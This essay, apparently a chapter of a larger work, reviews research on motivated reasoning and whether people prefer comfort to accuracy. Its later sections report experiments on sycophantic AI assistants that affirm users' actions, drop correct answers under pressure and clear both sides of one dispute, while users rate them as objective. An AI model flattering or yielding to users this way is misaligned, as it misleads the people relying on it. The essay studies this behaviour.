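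Ditto's reply is right about the extreme case but too strong as a general rule. The owner's calculation shows that a prior belief can justify a lower opinion of a source when she can't observe its quality directly. A short description of a study leaves out details such as how carefully the researchers collected their data, and a surprising result is some reason to suspect carelessness. The reply works better when readers have all the relevant information, because they should then give identical methods nearly identical marks.

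The same reasoning applies to party labels. Voters who know little about a welfare policy can learn something about it from who supports it. If they use the label to fill gaps in their knowledge, it should matter less once they have the details, but thinking harder should make no difference. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments that found this pattern. This result supports the skeptics' view, at least for party labels, although having more to read could weaken a label's influence for other reasons.

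Ditto also points to experiments that gave participants equal prior beliefs and still found that they judged unwelcome information more harshly. This is difficult to arrange in politics. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that researchers have to manipulate what people want, and that nobody has yet done so cleanly. Experimenters can't randomly assign party loyalty, but they can assign sides in a legal case. When Babcock and colleagues did this, knowing their side while reading the case made participants' predictions diverge. Wishes therefore distort judgment in at least some settings, but the effect of 0.245 in political experiments may reflect any mixture of wishes and reasonable doubt.

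### When the source has already heard her opinion

So far, the adviser has formed his opinion without knowing the owner's, but an AI assistant often hears the user's opinion first, because people tend to put it in the question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* models a user who shares a hypothesis with an assistant. A neutral assistant would offer examples drawn from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws them from the world as it would be if the user were right. The user doesn't know this and updates their beliefs as if the examples were ordinary evidence.

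Suppose 100 café owners have the same information and think a street is 60% likely to be busy. Sixty of them tell the assistant that it is busy and 40 that it is quiet. With neutral examples, all 100 would gradually converge on the truth. With sycophantic ones, the 60 would become more and more certain that the street is busy and the 40 that it is quiet. The group's average belief would still be 60%, whichever is true, even though each owner would feel that she had learned a great deal.

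An owner can become nearly certain quickly. If she starts at 60% and receives five examples that are each twice as likely on a busy street as on a quiet one, her odds go from 1.5 to 1 up to 48 to 1, or 98%. All five examples could be true, so checking each one wouldn't show her that the fault is in how the assistant chose them.

The researchers tested this with a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to guess it over three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. In each round, participants typed their guess, rated how likely it was to be right from 0 to 100, and then received another sequence. The rule was simply that all three numbers were even, but many narrower rules, such as "each number goes up by two", also fit the first sequence. The chatbot's instructions differed between groups:

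| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | -56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | -20.6 points |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot was about as unhelpful as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses, and its users also became more confident. A fifth group, whose chatbot praised their thinking but had no instructions about sequences, found the rule 11.8% of the time. The difference in discovery rates between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance, but the gap between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is much too large to be. People who saw random sequences were also the most likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating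 (16%, compared with 2% in the confirming group), so the exact confidence figures are less certain.

Hardly any participants can have cared whether the rule was "even numbers" or "goes up by two", so the experiment is good evidence that agreement can mislead people who don't mind which answer is true. It is weaker evidence about beliefs that people care about, since the puzzle was abstract and took about five minutes.

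It is also unclear how reasonable these users were, because they had typed in their guess before the chatbot replied and could have wondered whether it was just agreeing with them. An owner who allowed for this would come to distrust constant agreement. Suppose she thinks an assistant is equally likely to be good, poor or a flatterer that always agrees, with the good and poor ones agreeing 66% and 54% of the time as before. After five agreements in a row, she should be 85% sure that it is a flatterer. Agreement keeps raising her opinion of the assistant only if she has ruled out flattery from the start. That assumption may be sensible for a stranger who hasn't heard her views, but it is hard to defend for an assistant that has just read them.

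### Where inference and comfort come apart

If the owner relies on agreement only because she has nothing better, she should stop as soon as she has something better. When she is shown the 60% and the 80%, she should be glad to have the record and switch without looking for faults in it. Agreement should also count for less with her on subjects she knows little about, and for nothing when the adviser is only repeating what she told him.

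The best way to distinguish this view from wishful thinking is to give someone good news she doesn't expect. Suppose a café owner is convinced that her café will fail, and an adviser tells her it will thrive. If wishes distort her judgment, she should find him more believable than an adviser who brings equally unexpected bad news. If she judges sources by whether they agree with her, she should suspect that he doesn't know what he is talking about. Eil and Rao found that good news made a difference and confirmation alone did not, which counts against this view where self-image is involved.

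This view cannot explain some behavior. People who only want to be right have no reason to pay to avoid a test result, or to log in a second time on a Sunday to look at an account balance they have already seen.

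## Tests of awareness, stakes and later regret

Suppose the café owner has followed the reassurance. We could ask her whether its pleasantness influenced her, pay her to judge the two answers correctly, and find out later whether the warning felt as bad as she had feared. The four explanations predict different results, and researchers have run experiments on all three questions, though mostly for other purposes.

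### Do people know what moved them?

If the owner knowingly gave up accuracy for comfort, she should be able to say so. Under the other explanations, she should sincerely deny that comfort influenced her.

People usually deny being biased. The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues found that people think biases such as wishful thinking affect others more than themselves, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. Later researchers found that even people who admit to past bias tend to deny that it affected the judgment they just made.

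A denial is weak evidence, though, because people may know what influenced them and be embarrassed to say so. Admissions are more informative, and Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) obtained many in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*. In their first two studies, 122 people judged nine claims each and 225 people judged five each, including "God exists" and "genetically modified foods are safe to eat". Participants said whether they believed each claim, where their evidence pointed and how justified they felt. In one study, they estimated what a perfectly objective listener would conclude after hearing all their evidence, which is close to the standard Kunda thought people hold themselves to.

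Participants also rated four possible benefits of believing each claim. Two were moral, such as being a better friend and family member. The other two, having an easier life and being liked more, were practical.

Participants believed a claim 90% of the time when they thought their evidence favored it and 17% of the time when they thought it did not. But for the fifth of claims with the greatest moral benefits, they believed the claim 43% of the time even when they thought their evidence did not favor it, and they generally felt justified in these beliefs. Practical benefits made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for moral benefits.

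Participants in the second study divided 100 points among possible reasons for each belief they held. On average, they gave 59 points to evidence, 16 to moral benefits, 12 to practical benefits and 13 to anything else. Cusimano and Lombrozo emphasize that moral reasons received more points than practical ones, but the difference is only about four points. Some people may well know that they hold a belief partly because it makes life easier. But four of the six options were benefits of believing, so the list may have led people to give them points.

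#### Catching the bias as it happens

These participants thought they were biased, but they could have been wrong about that too. So Cusimano and Lombrozo gave 1,070 other people a reason to be biased and checked whether they noticed. Each participant read about one of two real studies of tipping in Houston restaurants. The studies had similar methods, but one found that ethnic minority customers left smaller tips than white customers, and the other found no difference. Some read only about the methods and aims, while others also read the results.

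Participants who didn't know the results rated the first study's quality 3.84 on a seven-point scale, and those who did rated it 3.49. Ratings of the second study hardly differed (3.63 and 3.65). Earlier beliefs are an unlikely explanation for the first study's lower rating, because people in a pilot study tended to guess that Black customers tipped less, which was the result participants marked down.

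Participants then rated how much their views about whether judging people by race is disrespectful had influenced them. The average was 4.24 among those who had read the unwelcome result, 3.59 among those who had read only that study's methods and aims, and 3.40 among those who had read the welcome result. They reported no such increase for their views about judging people by sex, which had no bearing on the results. Overall, 74% thought their views about race had influenced them by the right amount.

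A third study, with 700 people, tested the blind spot directly. Only 53% accepted the unwelcome result, compared with 70% who accepted the welcome one. People who accepted the unwelcome result thought that concern about respect had influenced others (4.7 out of 7) more than themselves (3.6). People who did not accept it rated the influence on themselves and on others at about 4.5 each, so they showed no blind spot.

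But the blind spot remained when the question was about wishful thinking. Participants rated others as more swayed than themselves by how desirable it would be for Black and white people to tip the same. The two questions describe very similar motives, but people seem readier to admit to a motive when it sounds like respect than when it sounds like desire. This suggests that the blind spot partly reflects what people are willing to admit.

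The fourth study, with 800 people, was about medical treatment for teenagers with gender dysphoria (distress at a mismatch between their gender identity and the sex recorded at birth), a subject on which people can have moral worries about erring in either direction. Participants said how much they worried about wrongly concluding that treatment helps and about wrongly ruling it out. They then read one of two results from a Dutch study of 70 teenagers taking puberty blockers, either that the teenagers' psychological functioning had improved or that their gender dysphoria had not.

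The researchers accounted for participants' earlier guesses about the treatment. Each extra point of worry about wrongly concluding that it helps, relative to worry about wrongly concluding that it doesn't, lowered the odds of accepting the first result by about 19% and raised the odds of accepting the second by about 27%. Participants tended to cite the worry that fitted their verdict, and about three-quarters thought they had given it the right weight. Two further studies, with 600 and 1,000 people, produced the same pattern.

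Participants may have guessed at these answers rather than observed their own reasoning. Someone who calls it disrespectful to judge people by race, and then rejects a finding about race, can easily guess that the two are connected. Cusimano and Lombrozo also leave open whether the participants reasoned badly, since demanding more evidence for a belief that would do more harm if it were wrong can be sensible.

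#### Why loyalty is a better excuse than comfort

People may admit to moral motives because they think such motives justify a belief. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, tested this with stories about other people. In one, campus police are investigating Adam's childhood friend John because they found cocaine in his room. John says it isn't his and asks Adam to trust him, but Adam then learns several things that make John look guilty.

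Each of 839 participants read one of six stories. They estimated what an impartial AI system would conclude from everything the main character knew, and then said what the character ought to believe:

| Hopeful belief | Impartial estimate | What the character ought to believe |
|---|---|---|
| A newlywed's marriage will last | 49% | 68% |
| A husband will survive a rare cancer | 24% | 36% |
| An approaching Black man is not dangerous | 30% | 39% |
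| A badly behaved new pupil will behave tomorrow | 17% | 25% |
| A friend is innocent of possessing cocaine | 39% | 44% |
| An approaching woman is a surgeon, not a nurse | 30% | 31% |

In every story but the last, participants thought the character should be more hopeful than the evidence warranted. They also thought the evidence allowed the character to be more hopeful than the AI system. The most hopeful estimate they considered consistent with the evidence averaged 54% for the character and 50% for the AI system, while the least hopeful was 19% for both. They had therefore lowered the standard of evidence only for the morally good belief. The shift is small, but 17% of participants went further and recommended a belief outside the range they had said the evidence allowed.

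A second experiment, with 1,021 people, is closer to the café example. Adam now shares everything he knows with Jasmine, who has lost touch with John. Both decide that John is innocent, Adam out of loyalty and Jasmine because it upsets her to think of anyone getting involved in drugs. Across four similar stories, participants rated the hopeful belief 5.02 out of 7 for being justified and permissible when the motive was moral, and 4.34 when it was a mere preference. They also thought the morally motivated believers had better evidence (3.87 versus 3.37), although both characters had the same information. When both characters followed the evidence instead, participants judged the one with a moral reason to be hopeful slightly more harshly.

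So the owner's friends might forgive her for believing her sister's reassurance out of loyalty. They would probably be less forgiving if she believed it because the warning upset her, and she may judge herself by the same standard.

These findings count against one part of Kunda's theory, that people must think themselves objective. They support the idea that people knowingly give up accuracy for something they value, but the values people readily admit to are loyalty, respect and the safety of others. Pointing out the bias won't help someone who already knows about it and approves. Cusimano and Lombrozo suggest persuading people that impartiality matters more, but they knew of no study that had tried this.

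People motivated by comfort mostly deny it. Their denial rules out only the explanation that they openly trade accuracy for comfort, since they could be making the trade knowingly and hiding it out of shame. To distinguish the remaining explanations, researchers need a test that doesn't rely on people admitting their motives.

### Does paying for accuracy help?

One such test is to pay people for correct answers. If they are trading accuracy for comfort, they should then give up less accuracy. If they don't notice the conflict, or rely on agreement because they have nothing better to go on, payment should improve their accuracy only if it leads them to better information. On Kunda's account, payment could reduce the bias or make it worse.

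#### Patterns that could mean a shock

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test. In an Amsterdam laboratory, the researchers connected 60 people to a device that gave shocks to the wrist, at a strength each person had rated between 7 and 9 out of 10 for pain. A striped patch flashed on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and participants said whether it leaned left or right. On each trial, they knew that one direction was dangerous. If the patch leaned that way, they had a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds, whatever they answered. The only benefit of misreading a dangerous patch as safe was that it could make the wait easier.

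The researchers measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones. Someone who always answered "safe" would score 100, and someone with no bias would score 0. The bias makes people more accurate on safe patterns and less accurate on threatening ones, so their total number of correct answers can stay the same.

Three more experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money. Two of them also used new tasks. In one, participants judged which way a series of eight patches tended to lean, and in the other, whether most of 100 dots were red or blue.

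| Threat and task | Participants | Bonus for accuracy | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, one patch | 60 | €1 or €20 | 4.1 |
| Loss, one patch | 221 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 |
| Loss, eight patches | 426 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 |
| Loss, colored dots | 407 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 |

On average, participants correctly identified 78% of safe patterns and 70% of threatening ones. Earlier beliefs can't explain the gap, because the researchers kept changing which pattern was dangerous. Fear probably didn't just make people careless either, since their accuracy when there was no threat was between 70% and 78%. Some participants might have thought their answers affected the losses, but the 81% who correctly said their answers had no effect were about as biased as the rest.

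In all four experiments, wishful thinking was stronger when the pattern was harder to read. In the shock experiment, it was about 2.5 points for the easy and medium patches and about 8 points for the hardest. Evidently, people's wishes affect what they see mainly when the evidence is unclear, much as Kunda's students exaggerated only as far as the facts allowed.

#### What the money did

Engelmann and colleagues had expected larger bonuses to reduce the bias. They started from a model similar to Brunnermeier and Parker's, in which people weigh the relief of a hopeful belief against the money they lose by being wrong:

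wishful thinking = (2 × σ × q × Z) / (M + 2λ)

M is the prize for accuracy, Z is how bad the shock or loss would be, q is its probability after a threatening pattern, σ is how much dread matters to the person, and λ is how hard it is to believe something other than what one saw. Suppose the bias is 10 points when the prize is £1 and 2λ is equivalent to £9. Raising the prize to £20 should then reduce the bias to 10 × 10/29, or about 3.4 points.

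Nothing like this happened in the first three experiments. When participants could lose money on a single patch, for example, the bias was 16.6 points with a bonus of £0.10 and 17.0 points with a bonus of £8. They took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder when the bonus was larger, so they did care about the money. With £8 at stake, they identified 60.3% of threatening patterns, compared with 71.2% of patterns when no loss was possible. The 10.9-point difference cost them about £0.87 on average.

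One could defend the model by assuming that λ is so large that the money hardly matters. If 2λ were equivalent to £199, a £20 prize would reduce a 10-point bias only to 9.1 points. But the model also predicts that the bias will grow in proportion to Z, whatever the value of λ. When the researchers raised the possible loss from £0.10 to £5, participants became more anxious, but their bias increased by only about 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

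Bonuses had more effect in the dot task, because participants could look at the dots for up to 40 seconds and count them. Larger bonuses raised accuracy a little overall. They also reduced wishful thinking among the 38% who said they sometimes counted, but not among the 53% who never did. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias. Participants chose whether to count, so these groups may have differed in other ways.

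Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception takes no effort up to a certain limit and is impossible beyond it, and that the limit depends on how clear the evidence is. If so, paying the café owner for an accurate forecast would help only if it got her to gather more evidence, for example by asking neighboring cafés what they take in a week. Thinking harder about the two answers she already has would leave her just as hopeful.

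Relief from dread appears to distort judgment more than the pleasure of anticipating a prize. In a fifth experiment, 600 people faced the same possible earnings, described to half of them as losses and to the other half as gains. The bias was about 14 points for losses. For gains it reversed, and participants were about 5 points more accurate when the pattern meant they would win nothing. Some may have been hedging, so that they could earn the accuracy bonus if they missed the gain. The difference between losses and gains might help explain why Barron, who studied money people could win, found no sign that they favored good news.

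Most of the earlier studies that Engelmann and colleagues review also found that paying people for accuracy did little to reduce bias. Simmons and Massey offered football fans up to $50 for accuracy, but the fans remained overly optimistic about their own team. Zimmermann, however, found that payment reduced the bias in how people recalled feedback.

#### Paying partisans for the right answer

Payments work better on political partisans. Democrats and Republicans often disagree about facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found that small payments for correct answers sharply narrowed the gap between the parties. Also paying people to admit they didn't know narrowed it further. *You Cannot Be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) found that payments also reduced partisan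 differences in reports about the economy, as did simply asking people to answer accurately.

A few dollars or a polite request can hardly have taught anyone the unemployment rate, so the payments changed what people said more than what they believed. Many partisans must have known that the loyal answer was doubtful and given it anyway to support their side. Others didn't know the answer and gave the one that favored their party. Participants watching for a shock had no side to support, and their mistakes were probably mistakes of perception.

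Some of the partisan gap remains even when people are paid to be accurate. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, paid Americans to judge correctly whether political headlines were true. This reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mostly because people became more willing to believe true news that favored the other party. The remaining bias could reflect wishes, or the reasonable doubts that complicate the meta-analysis of partisan bias.

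The experiments with threatening patterns directly concern comfort, and they support the view that wishes distort judgment. They don't support Kunda's suspicion that higher stakes would make the bias worse, since participants tried harder but were no more biased. Reasonable inference can't explain the results, because the patterns gave people no reason to expect good news. The idea that people are less optimistic when optimism would harm them more also fits the results poorly, although it may still describe what people choose to say. The view that people overlook the conflict is right about the remedy, since money helped most when trying harder could help people see more clearly.

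### Is the truth as bad as people expect?

People who expect the truth to hurt more than it does will pay too much to avoid it.

Levine and Cohen (2018), in *You can handle the truth*, compared what people expect from honesty with what they experience. Some participants tried to be completely honest in every conversation for three days, while others only imagined doing so. Other groups focused on being kind, or on being conscious of how they communicated. In two laboratory experiments, participants answered difficult personal questions honestly with someone close to them, or gave that person honest negative feedback. The University of Chicago's *People can afford to be more honest than they think* reports that, in all the experiments, honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer to others than participants expected. Levine and Cohen concluded that avoiding honesty may be a mistake,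 because people miss experiences they value in the long run and would want to repeat.

That willingness to repeat the experience is better evidence than a lack of regret, because these people had tried the alternative. But most of the findings are about telling the truth, whereas the café owner has trouble hearing it. The participants could also choose their words, and three days may be too short for the damage from a harsh remark to show.

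The findings help explain why she hears so much reassurance. An adviser who overestimates how badly she will take the warning may keep it to himself. In a pilot study for *Just letting you know…* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022), researchers with food or marker on their faces approached people. Fewer than 3% of 155 people mentioned it. In five further experiments, people underestimated how much others wanted constructive feedback. But people may want feedback without enjoying it, and a smudge is much easier to fix than a bad location for a café.

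Le and Chopik (2025) note in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* that needlessly hurtful honesty, such as telling someone you dislike their gift or cooking, can damage relationships and well-being. A kind lie may do some good in such cases. The warning about the rent is different because the owner can still act on it. Le and Chopik also cite research showing that friends hardly agree on which of them are honest, so the owner may have trouble telling a frank adviser from a tactful one.

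Le et al. (2025), in *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, found that perceiving a partner as honest goes with a better relationship even when the perception is wrong. An owner who wrongly thinks her first adviser is frank could be just as pleased with him as if he were, and even an honest adviser can be mistaken about the street.

The evidence on regret concerns the social discomfort of frank conversation. It has little bearing on whether wishes distort judgment or whether agreement is sound evidence. It also doesn't settle whether people knowingly give up accuracy for comfort, since someone can do that and still be wrong about what they get in return. It does weaken the argument that people who make this trade must be gaining more than they lose.

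Under the rating formula, such an error can change the owner's choice. She expects the reassurance to feel like +2 and the warning like -1, so she heeds the warning only if her weight on accuracy, a, is above 15. If the warning would really feel like 0 after the first few minutes, the difference in comfort would be 2 points instead of 3, and she should heed the warning whenever a is above 10. If her a is 12, she will follow the reassurance, even though she sees the odds correctly and the warning would suit her better by her own standards.

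## Whether users of AI assistants prefer comfort to accuracy

Suppose the café owner asks an AI assistant instead of an acquaintance, and mentions that she is about to sign the lease. The assistant may then favor the answer she hopes for. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested how people rate assistants that do this.

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users when accuracy does not warrant it. If a street has plenty of customers, an assistant that tells a business owner so is being accurate, not sycophantic, even if the answer pleases her. Researchers often can't check whether agreement is warranted, because people ask for advice on matters with no agreed answer, such as whether to end a friendship. Many researchers therefore measure how much an assistant sides with the user.

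The studies also measure sycophancy differently. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, counted replies that affirm what the user did. By this measure, a reply can be sycophantic even if it contradicts the user. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" disagrees with them but affirms what they did. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, mainly counted how many of the assistant's arguments supported the choice the user was already leaning toward.

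### What users say they want

When asked in the abstract, people put accuracy first. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Coelho and Hale, 2026) surveyed people internationally about their expectations of AI. Naveed and Fain report that respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. In the rating formula, this suggests that many people's *a* is above zero. The survey doesn't show how *a* compares with *c*, because respondents didn't have to give up any comfort when they mentioned truthfulness.

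People also look to AI less than to people close to them for comfort. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important various kinds of support would be, some for support from an AI system and others for support from someone close to them. Those rating support from a person gave more weight to understanding and care (by 0.77 standard deviations) and to validation (by 0.64). The two groups' ratings of practical advice and new perspectives hardly differed.

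### What they prefer after a conversation

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models affirm what users have done or plan to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the posters' actions in 51% of cases.

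Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then tested how users respond. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant over eight rounds.

People in the third experiment rated the endorsing assistant's answers 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. They also placed more trust in its competence (by 0.43 points) and integrity (by 0.45), and were more willing to return to it with similar questions (by 0.61). But they were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The comforting answers may therefore have harmed the other person in the relationship, who was not part of the conversation.

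These users don't seem to have thought they were giving up accuracy. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic assistants as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Stanford University (2026) attributes this partly to the assistants rarely telling users they were "right" and instead endorsing them in neutral, academic-sounding language. One user asked whether they were wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The assistant called this "unconventional" but attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

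Someone who knowingly trades accuracy for comfort would not describe the comforting source as objective, or at least would have no need to, so the ratings fit better with the other three explanations. But the study had no independent measure of accuracy. Forum members' verdicts are only opinions, and the live conversations had no verdict, only the participant's side of the story.

People made a similar misjudgment when discussing politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports on conversations with chatbots about four highly polarized issues. Participants rated the flattering chatbots as less biased, although the researchers had instructed those chatbots to take the participant's side. We would expect this from people who are sure they are unbiased, since a source that shares their slant will look neutral to them. Naveed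 and Fain report that the sycophantic conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, however, standard models had no effect on attitudes, and only chatbots explicitly instructed to flatter or challenge users had any effect, and then only sometimes.

#### Choosing among three assistants

Ratings of a single assistant don't show whether people would choose it over another, so Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabeled assistants, in random order. A sycophantic assistant affirmed the user's views, a neutral one offered several perspectives, and a third questioned the user's reasoning. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with about 33% expected if people had chosen at random.

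People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than people who chose other assistants to say that their chosen assistant understood them best. They were also more likely than people who chose the challenging assistant to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

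In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people talked to the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. They rated the sycophantic one much higher for validation (by 0.73 standard deviations) and for understanding and care (by 0.54), but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. These users apparently knew they were getting more comfort and did not mistake it for better information. Like the café owner when she thinks both answers are 70% likely to be right, they chose based on comfort.

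The appeal of a sycophantic assistant lasted for at least three weeks. In a study of 1,364 people, participants had 12 conversations with an assistant about personal matters, except for a control group that had no assistant. The researchers picked topics on which a user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic assistant consistently felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one. They also said they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social life, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

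### The most accurate assistant and its ratings

Naveed and Fain measured both accuracy and approval. They made four assistants from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing its instructions. The default version had no special instructions. The objective one had to put accuracy before agreement, correct mistakes directly and change its position only for a good reason. The mildly sycophantic one had to affirm the user first and raise concerns gently. The strongly sycophantic one could never tell users they were wrong and had to back down whenever they pushed back.

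The researchers tested the four versions on standard sets of questions before any participants talked to them:

| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on general knowledge, no pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct at the end of a conversation under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a situation | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
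| Cleared both sides of the same dispute | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

The top row shows that the instructions hardly affected how well the model answered when nobody argued with it. The second row used different questions, and a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong or alternative answer. Even the default version ended up wrong about 40% of the time. In the last row, the model received two accounts of the same conflict, one from each side, and the strongly sycophantic version usually told both sides that they were not at fault.

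Next, 200 people each talked to one of the four versions about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated the conversations on five-point scales. After adjusting for topic and participants' initial views, the researchers found that the objective assistant scored lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. It also scored lower than both sycophantic versions for respect and satisfaction.

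Neither sycophantic version clearly beat the default on any of these measures. The strongly sycophantic version scored about 0.03 points above the default for respect and 0.12 below it for satisfaction. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Users gave similar ratings to an assistant that kept to the right answer in 60% of the pressure tests and to one that did so in 9%.

The assistants had little effect on participants' opinions. Ratings changed in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between versions. However, participants' confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant and only 3.6% of those with the default. Losing confidence may be good on a contested question, but it is unlikely to feel good, and it may have contributed to the low ratings.

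In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors, then revised both with feedback from one of the assistants. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which assistant had helped. Scores rose by an average of 0.34 points with the objective version, 0.29 with the default, 0.32 with the mildly sycophantic version and 0.24 with the strongly sycophantic one. Final quality did not clearly differ. People using the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with about 7 for the mildly sycophantic version, but this extra work brought no measurable gain. The task may have been too easy to show one, since 64% of participants described their written English as advanced.

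#### What the low ratings do and don't mean

Naveed and Fain explicitly reject the conclusion that these users preferred falsehood. The study measured accuracy and collected ratings in different tasks. The raters discussed policies on which reasonable people disagree, so they never saw the objective assistant keep a correct answer while another version changed it. They could not see its main advantage, much as students who saw only one dictionary had little sense of what its number of entries meant.

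The objective assistant was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers brief and point out flaws even when nobody had asked. Naveed and Fain therefore could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone, and users might have liked an assistant that held its position just as firmly but was friendlier.

In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied both whether the reply endorsed the user and whether it sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Endorsement raised the ratings, while warmth had no clear effect of its own. This suggests that style alone does not explain the low ratings. But a neutral tone is milder than bluntness, so users could still rate a blunt assistant lower for its manner.

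### When extra flattery backfires slightly

Conlon and Schwardmann tested the opposite change, adding sycophancy to an assistant that already had the usual amount. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30. In one, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenters would double whatever they sent, but there was a 10% chance that it would be lost. Other tasks included dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, and estimating a tax bill.

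Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or chatted for a few minutes with one of two assistants. The default assistant resembled ordinary consumer products, and 62% of its arguments supported the participant's leaning. The researchers told the other assistant to help participants feel confident in their leaning, and 77% of its arguments supported it.

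Participants liked the more sycophantic conversations slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated them 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference is only weakly distinguishable from chance. Their choices about using the chatbot again could have real consequences, because the researchers carried out one such choice for a random 1% of participants.

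These effects are tiny. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised usefulness by 0.18 points, more than twice as much as the extra sycophancy lowered it. The more sycophantic assistant also mentioned fewer facts, and on tasks with a correct answer it gave that answer less often. Users may have rated it lower because they noticed it was less help, not because they disliked flattery. If so, accuracy affects ratings a little when people are trying to solve a problem.

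#### Slanted advice that still informs

The same experiment tested whether sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already favor. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effect, and 82% expected people with opposite leanings to end up further apart. Without advice, the two groups' choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. A conversation with the default assistant instead narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, while the more sycophantic assistant left it about the same.

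Slanted advice can still move people toward the middle because it contains information. Suppose one owner leans toward signing a lease and hears three arguments for it and two against, while another leans against signing and hears the reverse. Each may hear an objection they hadn't considered, and if so, both could become less certain. On tasks with a correct answer, the default assistant also made people somewhat more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

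Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some sycophancy and correct for it. If the owner knows that assistants are usually enthusiastic, she can take lukewarm praise as a warning. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least once a week moved further toward the middle than those who used it less. But users don't always correct for it. In the number puzzle, the ordinary chatbot left people more confident, though few of them found the rule. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that advice on politics or personal conflicts may work differently from advice on the decisions they studied.

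Users may react differently to agreement and to compliments. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) found that agreement without flattery increased trust in AI, while attitudes toward self-driving cars hardly changed. This makes sense if users take agreement as a sign of competence, because an assistant that also compliments them gives them a reason to suspect it would compliment anyone. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement raised trust in an assistant's integrity less when the reply was warm and human.

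### When accuracy takes effort

An accurate answer can also be unwelcome because it takes longer to read. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true. For each claim, they gave a first answer and could then ask for advice, which came in one of eight styles. On average, they were right 56% of the time before the advice and 72% afterwards.

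One style of advice gave step-by-step reasoning. For the claim that the Great Wall of China is made of reinforced concrete, the reasoning was that the builders had to withstand only swords and spears, so they did not need concrete, and that they mostly used stone or packed earth. This style raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points, but participants ranked it only third. Their clear favorite, which surrounded the relevant fact with loosely related ones, raised accuracy by about 10 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

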